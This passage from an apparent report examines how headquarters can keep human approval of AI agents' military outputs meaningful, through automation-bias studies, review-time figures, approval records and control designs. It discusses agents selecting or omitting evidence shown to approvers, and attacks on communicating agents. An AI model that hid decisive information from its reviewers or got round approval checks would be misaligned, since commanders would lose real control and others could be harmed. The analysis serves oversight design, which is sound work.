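Keeping approval records secret is a greater burden than storing them. An approval record that cites an informant's report takes on the report's classification, so the transport company can't open the record to check its order. The headquarters can divide the record in two. The company sees the order's hash, the approver's role, the permitted use and the expiry time, while the sources, comments and dissent stay on the classified network. If a hash covers only a few possible texts, an outsider can hash each one and find the match, so the software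 should add a long random number to anything secret before hashing it. The full log also reveals how the brigade makes decisions, which makes the log a target for enemy intelligence.

Detailed logs also put the staff under surveillance. A record of which reports a captain opened, and for how long, could end up in her performance review. She might then leave documents open on her screen, which would make the log misleading. A reasonable compromise is to save screen displays and reading activity only for large or irreversible actions, limit access to investigators and safety staff, and log everyone who consults these records.

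People who expect an investigation may also write with the investigator in mind. A reviewer can protect himself by adding "recommend further verification" to every draft, which makes the one comment that matters easy to miss. Others will settle difficult questions in conversation and leave nothing in writing. CSET recommends that units document AI flaws and users' mistakes much as the services already report mishaps. US forces keep safety investigations of aircraft accidents separate from those that can lead to punishment, so that crews will speak openly about errors. A headquarters could do the same by letting officers report a near miss with an AI summary to a safety officer, outside the approval record. The approval record can't offer that protection because it is meant to identify who was responsible.

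## Whether human approval is a real check

A complete approval record shows which officer approved an order and which version he saw, but not whether he would have stopped a bad order. Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement.

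### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant identified ten partly hidden aircraft, in 7 or 10 seconds each. In most rounds, an adviser recommended an answer after the participant's first attempt, and the participant could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

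People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. The differences are modest, but the finding may matter to a headquarters that gives its staff a one-hour introduction to a new tool.

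However, changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, against the 2.5 expected from coin tosses, so many would have been wise to follow a well-tested adviser. The 23 per cent measures how much advice influenced people, including when it was right.

A later experiment distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covered AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft for themselves.

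| Result | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change to the AI's right answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice rounds only (adjusted, with 95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) |

The 3.9 per cent looks reassuring partly because the 516 rounds include those in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. The last row is more useful to a headquarters that wants to know what happens when a draft is wrong. It also adjusts for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex.

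The figures of about 45 per cent are weak evidence that people reject good advice nearly half the time. Kahn and colleagues describe the counted rounds as those in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about four-ninths of them, which gives about 524 rounds with advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). That is close to the 516 counted, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice.

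The same problem would make automation bias look smaller than it is, because wrong advice can't spoil an answer that is already wrong. If first answers were as accurate as in practice (77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for the public), then when the AI contradicted a right answer, cadets gave it up about one time in ten and the public one time in three. These estimates are rough, but they concern cases where an approver is the last safeguard.

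Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. This is sensible if the description is true, but a headquarters that displays "extensively tested" beside a model nobody has tested on road reports may mislead its best-trained officers in particular.

Kahn and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results. The cadets were also volunteers, scored much higher in practice and took the test three years after the public did. They were students, with no enemy nearby and no superior waiting for an answer. Neither experiment tested serving officers or advice from a language model, which can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. The design also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as failing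 to notice that a summary has left out the light vehicles that can still cross the bridge.

Better software doesn't necessarily make people better reviewers. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An officer who has read 199 correct summaries has good reason to trust the next one, so he is poorly prepared to notice if it is wrong.

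### Patriot and Aegis

Military organisations can also teach their people how far to trust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, CSET, 2024) compares two US air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track and identify aircraft and missiles. Both can fire without a human command but also have modes in which a person must decide whether to fire.

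Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and neglected judgement. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews another reason to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

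CSET reports that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and fired on a wrongly identified track after a person confirmed the engagement. This mode is level 5 on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale, where the machine acts only if a human agrees.

The Navy preferred to have people make the decisions. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track on Aegis, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as military and descending.

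Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat this as algorithm aversion, meaning that the crew rejected a correct output. CSET says the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because teaching sailors to trust Aegis more would not have helped a crew that misread it.

A change in the threat made the Patriot crews' task harder. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of combat in 2003, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system had raised a false alarm on one sortie in a thousand, it would have produced 41 false alarms and at most nine real ones, so at least 82 per cent of its alarms would have been wrong. A crew trained to fire quickly on every alarm would have been dangerous even with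 a system that correctly identified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights.

Boredom adds to the difficulty. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic", Breaking Defense reported. Staff officers who approve correct fuel summaries all night do similarly monotonous work, though it is usually less stressful.

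Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation for these accidents. It blames the way the military buys and develops software, and uses the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as case studies. In an earlier Patriot failure, the system lost precision in tracking missiles after running for a long time, a fault that operators could not have repaired by being more vigilant. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

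The comparison of Patriot and Aegis draws on a few accidents under very different conditions, so it can't measure how much doctrine or training changes the error rate. It does show that human confirmation has failed in combat, and that preferring human judgement also leads to errors.

### Review time at high volume

Even a careful officer needs time. Reports about Maven contain two figures that seem to show how much time he would get: the system produces 1,000 recommendations an hour, and a cell of about 20 people can do work that once took 2,000. If all 20 did nothing but review, each item would get

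20 people × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 items = 72 seconds

At 72 seconds per item, two people who both had to check every item would have 36 seconds each. But the 72-second figure comes from combining separate reports, and nobody measured a review that took that long.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in exercises, roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. The exercises covered the whole process of finding, identifying and prioritising targets and assigning them to firing units, so these 20 people were not full-time reviewers.

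The figure of 1,000 an hour began as a goal for human decisions. Probasco writes that Army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 good decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, called it a "new vision" that leaders were trying to meet, according to Breaking Defense. By March 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* was reporting, citing The Register, that Whitworth had said Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Either Whitworth had made a new claim, or the goal for human decisions was misreported as a figure for machine output.

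Reported wartime rates are much lower. Terrill reports 2,000 targets in 96 hours in the campaign against Iran, which would leave 20 reviewers almost an hour of one person's time for each target. Tom's Hardware cites a report of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which would leave about 29 minutes. These figures include only the targets that forces struck or processed. If staff had examined and dismissed nine candidates for every one they kept, the 29 minutes would fall to less than three. The number of reviewers is also unknown, and there is no reason to assume it was 20.

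The best-known claim about review time comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, reported that staff spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target proposed by Lavender, an Israeli system that searches data for suspected militants. The magazine's sources were anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military replied that its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

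Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had chosen to accept. No public measurement settles the dispute, but if they are right, the main human decision was the choice of threshold, which a commander made once and then applied to a great many people. Timing only the reviews of individual targets would not reveal that decision.

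### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

A headquarters can't judge whether its reviews work from the share of drafts that officers approve alone, though it may start there because the approval records already contain that figure. Two invented headquarters illustrate the problem.

| | First headquarters | Second headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Drafts with a serious error | 4 | 40 |
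| Errors that reviewers found and rejected | 4 | 4 |
| Drafts approved | 196 (98%) | 196 (98%) |
| Serious errors in approved drafts | 0 | 36 |

Reviewers in the first headquarters found every error. Reviewers in the second missed nine out of ten errors, and 18 per cent of the drafts they approved were wrong. Both headquarters had the same approval rate because the rate doesn't account for how many drafts were wrong to begin with. A low approval rate wouldn't prove that reviewers were finding errors either, since a reviewer can reject a third of all drafts at random.

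A headquarters can learn only a limited amount from civilian agent software, which often asks a programmer for permission before it runs a command. A high rate of clicks on "allow" might reflect inattention or a long series of harmless requests. The programmer usually set the task himself and can often restore a damaged file, whereas an approver in a headquarters may be sending other people's trucks down a mined road. If the approval rate rose with the number of requests while the share of harmful requests stayed the same, it could support NIST's warning about consent fatigue, but it could not be used to estimate how often officers approve bad orders.

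### Measuring review

**Time per item** can show that a review was too short. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word summary, so if he approves it after ten seconds, he has not read all of it. Averages can hide such approvals. Nine approvals at 5 seconds each and one at 11 minutes 15 seconds average 72 seconds, so the headquarters should count the reviews that fell below a minimum reading time.

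**The rate of changes and rejections** is more informative if somebody sorts the changes by importance. Restoring "damaged" where the model wrote "closed" counts as a correction, unlike moving a comma. The rate should also be compared across similar drafts. If one officer corrects 8 per cent of road summaries and another on the same shifts corrects none, the second may need help or may have received better drafts. Randomly swapping drafts between them would show which explanation is right.

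**Planted errors** let the headquarters estimate the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, which the approval rate does not measure. The headquarters inserts known mistakes into some drafts and counts how many the reviewers find. If they find 14 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 48 to 85 per cent. Finding 70 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 60 and 78 per cent. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors and 5 per cent of drafts contain a real error, 1.5 per cent of all drafts (0.05 × 0.30) would pass review with an error.

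The planted mistakes have to resemble the model's real ones, including omissions, or the test will measure how well officers spot absurdities. Rejected drafts are a good source of examples. A missed error could reach the transport company, so the gateway must block every test draft whatever the reviewer decides, and the system must reveal the error and supply the correct text as soon as the review ends. During live operations, running the test on copies of yesterday's drafts is safer. Staff should know that tests take place but not which drafts contain them. Knowing this may make them more alert, which is good, but the measured catch rate may then be higher than the rate on a night without tests.

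**Agreement with an earlier judgement** measures whether the AI changes the reviewer's mind. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment uses the right order, in which the person answers, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. An engineer officer could do the same with a sample of road reports by writing down which vehicles can cross each bridge before she opens the model's summary. Simple agreement isn't enough here either, because if she and the model each independently judge 90 per cent of bridges passable, they will agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

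Two other rates matter more, and the headquarters can calculate them once patrols have established the facts:

harmful changes = right first answers changed to match wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice

useful changes = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice

Suppose that, out of 100 bridges, the officer and the model are both right about 80 and both wrong about 2. Only the officer is right about 10, and only the model is right about 8. After seeing the model's summaries, she abandons her right answer on 3 of those 10 and corrects her wrong answer on 6 of those 8.

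| Who decides | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 80 + 8 = 88 |
| The officer alone | 80 + 10 = 90 |
| The officer after seeing the model's answer | 80 + 7 + 6 = 93 |

Her review is a real check because it produces five more right answers than the model would alone. If she had approved every summary without checking it, 88 answers would have been right, and the record would still have had her name on it. The exercise takes time, so it suits a weekly sample better than every draft. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs against automation bias made people engage critically with an output and verify it independently, so the sample may improve her reviews as well as measure them.

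### Davidovic's argument against late human judgement

All of these measures depend on a reviewer being able to find the error if she tries. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that for some agents a reviewer cannot. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Her claim covers language-model agents that combine battlefield data or manage a battle where the result may be lethal. She accepts that other agents may remain compatible with human control.

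She identifies four features that make such agents attractive to armed forces. They take the initiative, for instance by sending a drone for another look without asking. They interpret unstructured material, such as a patrol's notes and a commander's spoken wishes. They break a goal into smaller goals and reorder these as events change. They also keep a memory of earlier events that affects how they treat new ones. For example, an agent might rate an area as low-threat, then raise the rating because new radar data resemble a pattern that came before an earlier ambush.

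In each case, the agent does something that a person or a fixed program used to do. A conventional system requests human input at a threshold its designers set, but in the agents Davidovic describes, the language model determines when to request it. She adds that even if programmers write an explicit rule for this, the model still interprets it.

Her argument then depends on the minimum standard that human judgement must form part of an ordinary explanation of the outcome. Data analysis often explains why forces struck one target and not another. If an agent did the analysis and chose what to show, the commander's approval was necessary for the strike but explains little about it. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor whose police officer reports that the accused was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor decides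 to charge the accused, but what the officer withheld explains the mistake.

She considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they develop and test the agent. She agrees that humans needn't decide at every step, but thinks the agent's changing goals and memory put the outcome too far from anything its developers or commander intended. The second is that people can monitor the agent as it works. She replies that it makes too many decisions too quickly for people to follow, so the monitoring would need another AI, and the human would then be judging whether the agents performed well, not whether the target was lawful. The third is that a human still makes the final decision, which she answers with the example of the prosecutor.

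The argument has no data behind it, and Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. The argument also treats whether a person's judgement best explains the outcome as a matter of principle, when it partly depends on the workflow. When the engineer officer rang the patrol and learned that light vehicles could cross, her judgement became the best explanation for why they later did. A commander who received only one route and a button to approve it would fail the same standard, even though both cases can involve the same model.

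A headquarters could therefore test part of the claim by removing a decisive report from an agent's output, as the police officer removed the alibi, and counting how often reviewers notice. If they almost never do, Davidovic is right about that workflow, even if they catch every wrong number.

### Replies to Davidovic

**Fixed checkpoints outside the model** address Davidovic's point about rules that the model interprets, and she herself recommends controls that language models do not interpret. The gateway checks for a valid approval in ordinary code, so the agent cannot decide whether a person must approve an order. The problem in her prosecutor example remains, because the gateway can stop an order that lacks approval but cannot supply the evidence that the approver never saw. The checkpoint also does not control choices the agent makes before reaching it, such as which road to examine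 more closely.

Narrower tasks reduce the agent's initiative. The route agent could compare three named routes from a fixed list of sources, using measures the logistics officer has chosen, and start each task with no memory of earlier ones. It would then have few goals to reorder and no ability to send drones. This reply mostly accepts her argument, since it avoids the agents she objects to, and it gives up some of the flexibility that makes armed forces want them. Even in a small task, a model still interprets what it reads, and it can change "damaged" to "closed" in one sentence. If twelve narrow agents pass results to one another, together they may make choices that nobody would have given to a single agent.

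**Earlier human direction** lets people exercise judgement while it can still affect the result. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once forces field a system, and recommends certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Commanders can also give direction before each operation. If a commander orders that no loaded fuel truck may use a bridge with a limit below 40 tonnes, and a fixed program enforces that figure, her order is the reason a convoy avoids a weaker bridge, even if she never saw the report on that bridge.

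Like orders approved in advance, early direction works only for conditions that people can foresee and a program can check. If the instructions are vaguer, the agent has to interpret them. Early direction can't help with a fact that nobody anticipated, such as a hospital that has moved into a warehouse beside the road. Somebody has to notice the hospital before the convoy or the strike, and an approver who sees only what an agent selected may miss it.

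## A complete specification for one workflow

The following example, including its names, times and figures, is invented. A brigade must send 16 fuel trucks to a forward battalion that has enough fuel to last until 20:00. At 10:30 the logistics officer asks a route agent for options. The agent reads road reports, vehicle status and the weather forecast, ranks three routes, and drafts a movement order for the transport company's dispatch program.

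Before the agent ranks anything, a fixed program removes every road with a load limit below 40 tonnes, the minimum the commander has set. The agent then ranks the remaining roads by driving time alone: 95 minutes by the east road, 130 by the south and 185 by the north. It does not score exposure to attack, so the intelligence officer adds what she knows about each road in a comment.

### Outputs, rights and the approval record

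With the seven states from draft to withdrawn, the outputs stand like this at 13:00.

| Output | Produced by | Status | How it got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road report 17: the culvert on the east road carries 50 tonnes | Engineer patrol | Accepted | The patrol leader vouched for it at 09:30 |
| Vehicle status: 16 trucks fit to drive | Transport company clerk | Accepted | The clerk vouched for it at 11:00 |
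| Weather forecast to midnight | Weather section | Accepted | The forecaster vouched for it at 06:00 |
| Summary of road conditions | Route agent | Accepted | The engineer officer corrected one line and accepted the new text at 11:40 |
| Ranking of three routes, saved at 11:45 | Route agent | Accepted | The logistics officer accepted it at 11:50 |
| Live ranking on the map | Route agent | Draft | It changes with every report, so nobody can accept it |
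| Movement order 31, version 1 | Route agent | Rejected | It left out the spacing between trucks on the culvert |
| Movement order 31, version 2 | Logistics officer, from the agent's text | Released | Two officers accepted it by 12:10, the commander approved it at 12:40 and the duty officer released it at 12:55 |

The next table lists everyone's rights. The system refuses any action that it doesn't list.

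| Person or agent | May read | May recommend | May transmit | May accept, approve or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route agent, version 5.2 | Road reports, vehicle status and weather, to plan convoys | Ranked routes and a draft order, to the logistics officer, until 31 March | Nothing | Nothing |
| Messaging agent | Released movement orders | Nothing | Released movement orders, to the dispatch program | Nothing |
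| Engineer officer | Road reports, patrol logs and draft orders | Road conditions, to the logistics officer and commander | Nothing | Accepts content about roads |
| Logistics officer | Vehicle status, fuel, weather and road summaries | Convoy plans, to the commander | Nothing | Accepts convoy plans |
| Intelligence officer | Informants' reports and convoy plans | Threats to roads, to the commander | Nothing | Accepts threat assessments |
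| Commander | Everything in the brigade's workspace | Requests for support, to division | Orders, to her own units | Approves any convoy in the brigade's area |
| Deputy commander | The same | The same, in her absence | The same, in her absence | The same, in her absence |
| Chief of staff | Convoy plans and their sources | Convoy plans, to the commander | Nothing | Approves up to twelve trucks a day |
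| Duty officer | Approved orders and the delivery log | Nothing | Approved orders, to the transport company | Releases approved orders |
| System administrator | Settings and system logs | Changes to settings, to the commander | Nothing | Nothing |
| Supplier's engineer | Test data | New versions, to the administrator | Nothing | Nothing |

The logistics officer set the agent's task, so the agent's work counts as his. A convoy of this size requires a second person, here the commander, whose approval produced this record.

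| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and version | Record 2207, for movement order 31, version 2, with the hash of the exact text |
| Decision | Approved: 16 fuel trucks by the east road |
| Approver and authority | Colonel Marsh, as brigade commander, under her own authority |
| Time | 12:40, accurate to within one minute |
| Permitted use and expiry | One move by the transport company, leaving at 14:00. Lapses at 16:00 if the trucks have not left |
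| Hold condition | If anyone withdraws a road report listed here before departure, the trucks stay in the yard |
| Sources shown | Road report 17, vehicle status of 11:00, forecast of 06:00 and the saved ranking, with a copy of the screen |
| Model and settings | Route agent 5.2, settings file 14 |
| Acceptance and comments | Engineer officer, for the roads, 12:05: "Keep 50 metres between trucks on the culvert." Logistics officer, for the plan, 12:10 |
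| Dissent | Intelligence officer preferred the north road because a patrol saw a drone near the east road on Tuesday |
| Changes to the agent's draft | Logistics officer added the spacing and moved departure from 13:30 to 14:00 |
| Commander's reason | "The north road adds 90 minutes and brings the trucks home in the dark." |
| Release and reply | Duty officer, 12:55. The company confirmed at 13:05 that it would comply |

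### Four events

At 13:20 the patrol leader withdraws road report 17 because he measured the wrong culvert. The system puts the road summary and the saved ranking back under review. It can't withdraw the commander's approval, but she approved the hold condition along with the order, so the gateway sends the dispatch program a hold, which keeps the trucks in the yard. The gateway also alerts the commander, the engineer officer and the duty officer. The engineer officer has to get the right culvert measured. If it carries 45 tonnes, the engineer officer accepts a new report and the commander lifts the hold. If it carries 30, the commander withdraws the order and the logistics officer prepares another for the south road. If the patrol leader had called at 14:20, the hold condition would no longer have applied. The duty officer would have radioed the convoy at once, and the commander would have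 decided whether to stop it or turn it round.

Suppose instead that at 12:30 the commander is in a helicopter and nobody can reach her. After ten minutes the system passes the request to the deputy commander, who can approve all 16 trucks. If he is away too, the chief of staff can approve twelve, but only on a new order that the engineer and logistics officers have accepted. The system will then block any attempt to send the other four under his authority that day. If nobody answers, the trucks stay where they are. The battalion has fuel until 20:00 and the drive takes 95 minutes, so the convoy can leave as late as 18:25, which gives the staff almost six hours to find someone.

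If the network fails at 13:10, the transport company can still leave at 14:00 because it already has a signed order. It can't receive a withdrawal over the network, however, so it has to radio the duty officer just before it leaves. If the radio fails too, a standing rule lets the trucks go if the company has had contact with the brigade in the past hour, and 13:10 is recent enough. But if the patrol leader withdraws his report at 13:20, the trucks will still set off towards a culvert that nobody has measured. A limit of 30 minutes would have kept them in the yard, but it would also let an enemy stop convoys by jamming the brigade for half an hour. The commander has to choose the limit beforehand. If the network fails at 12:50, before release, the duty officer sends a signed paper copy by courier.

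Overnight, version 5.3 of the model replaces version 5.2. The agent's right to recommend covers only version 5.2, so the system refuses the new version's rankings. An order the commander approved the previous evening stays valid, because her approval covers a text that two officers checked. For the morning's convoy, the logistics officer works from a plain list of passable roads and driving times, or the administrator restores version 5.2 from the brigade's own copy. Version 5.3 must pass the acceptance tests before the commander signs a new right for it.

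The system also has to detect the update. If the brigade runs the model on its own computers, software can check a hash of the model's files at each start. If the supplier runs it, the brigade depends on the supplier to report the version correctly. Asking the model the same twenty route questions every morning would catch a large change in behaviour but could easily miss a small one.

### If the output were a target nomination

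The states and the record's fields would stay the same for a target nomination, but the entries for authority and review would change. An intelligence officer would have to accept the identification. A second analyst would have to check it against the original sources without first seeing the officer's conclusion, and a legal adviser would have to review it.

The approver would be the commander named in the rules of engagement, possibly at a higher headquarters. The chief of staff's delegation would not apply, and in the approver's absence the request could pass only to another commander with the same authority. Nobody could both accept and approve a nomination, even to save time. If anyone withdrew a source, the system would suspend the approval until the commander renewed it. The system cannot suspend the convoy's approval.

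In March 2026 Palantir said humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets in Maven, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. The statement doesn't identify which humans or what they must check first. A headquarters would have to specify both in these entries.

### Two published designs

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) addresses the risk that a company's model could become so embedded in military work that the company's policies limit what a state can do. It proposes a system with six layers. The first takes in data and records its source, and the second contains the models. The state controls the other four, which assign tasks to models, apply checks and human review, authorise action, and keep logs that allow a return to an earlier version.

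Their main addition to the convoy specification is that models should be replaceable. Every model would return its results in a common format, so that the brigade could exchange one for another, and the design would define a reduced mode for when no model is available. They suggest asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The brigade's mission could continue in a limited way, since the logistics officer can plan from a list of roads. Using a second model would be faster, but only if the brigade had already tested it and given it its own permission, and the brigade would have to keep testing it even if it never used it.

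Wei and Shu also warn that staff may adapt their expectations to whatever a dominant model does. Planners could stop considering roads that the agent never proposes, even if every permission is set correctly.

They leave out most of what the rights table contains. Their authorisation layer requires approval by designated people or institutions, but they name no roles and give no rights to individual agents. They forbid a model's output from directly triggering "kinetic, coercive, or strategically consequential action", but sending fuel trucks may not count as any of these. They describe their argument as conceptual and withhold the internal mechanisms as trade secrets, so outsiders can judge the principles but can't test the system.

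*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, includes an example closer to the convoy case. In it, an agent recommends resupply routes by consulting maps, forecasts and reports of dangerous areas, and sets out each option's advantages and risks. A coordinating agent divides a request among specialised agents, each with its own limited tools and data. A human must approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems.

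They also usefully consider attacks on the agents themselves. They cite a benchmark in which attacks on groups of communicating agents succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time without adequate safeguards. They would therefore authenticate the source of every instruction and watch for agents that drift from their authorised task.

Braga and colleagues set permissions by type of employment: administrative, strategic, operational or tactical. Administrative agents have the most freedom with non-sensitive data such as logistics records, while operational agents propose courses of action that the operational commander must approve. A convoy's route agent does both types of work, perhaps within one answer. It does administrative work when it compiles vehicle status and operational work when it proposes a road. Rights for each subject and recipient handle this better, although they take longer to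 write. The Brazilian proposal also has no separate steps for acceptance and release, and no procedure for model updates. It is also conceptual, and Braga and colleagues leave a prototype to future work. Neither design covers a road report that somebody withdraws after approval.

### Who may change the rules

The commander decides who may approve what and which rights each agent holds, and she sets thresholds such as the 40-tonne limit. Division can set minimum standards that she may tighten but not relax. The administrator carries out her decisions and maintains accounts, connections and backups. He is technically able to give himself any right in the table, so a second person must confirm each change, and each change goes into a log that another headquarters can check. The supplier may offer a new version but has no account that can install one.

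A change goes through five steps. Someone requests it in writing, a tester runs the acceptance tests on a copy of the system, the commander signs, the administrator installs it with a second person present, and the system gives the settings file a new number. This takes too long when an agent is misbehaving, so the duty officer may suspend the agent or narrow its rights immediately. Restoring the agent or widening its rights requires all five steps.

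This arrangement controls what a supplier can do to the system after delivery, but not which uses the contract allows or how the supplier trained the model beforehand. Both issues became public disputes in 2026.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Department of War had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, since March 2025. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept the department's terms. When it refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk under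 two laws.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier must not decide which lawful operations its software supports. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. A government lawyer said officials feared that in a disagreement Anthropic would "manipulate the software", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Thayer (2026) defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern is reasonable even if the supplier never alters the software, because a headquarters can't plan around a tool without knowing whether the contract covers the next task.

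Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms, and contests only the designation. A developer knows things about its model's failures that a buyer may not. That is a good reason to hear its advice on uses but a weaker reason to let its judgement prevail over the state's, and Anthropic doesn't ask for that in its brief.

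The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to its models once the department had deployed them. Anthropic's limits on use were contractual, and it could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude.

In the other case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had asked in April whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered". On 25 September it upheld the second designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority held the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract could make it unreliable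 in operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticises the ruling, the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates.

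On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Both rulings stand for now, so one designation is void and the other remains in force.

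Also on 20 November, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the California order. They might forbid a convoy planner, which neither limit would affect.

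Changing supplier may not remove such limits. OpenAI says its defence contracts also bar mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department therefore has to settle permitted uses when it buys a model, and the brigade's settings should list them so that no officer discovers a limit in the middle of an operation. Wei and Shu's list of threats covers suppliers that withdraw, but it omits what happened in this dispute, where the government told its own agencies to stop using the product. The remedy for a logistics officer whose route agent has stopped working is the same in both cases.

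### Acceptance tests

A tester who neither wrote the agent's instructions nor works for the supplier runs these tests on a copy of the system connected to a dummy dispatch program. Several of the tests adapt the measures that Braga and colleagues propose for a future prototype. The pass marks are illustrative.

| Test | Passes if | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|
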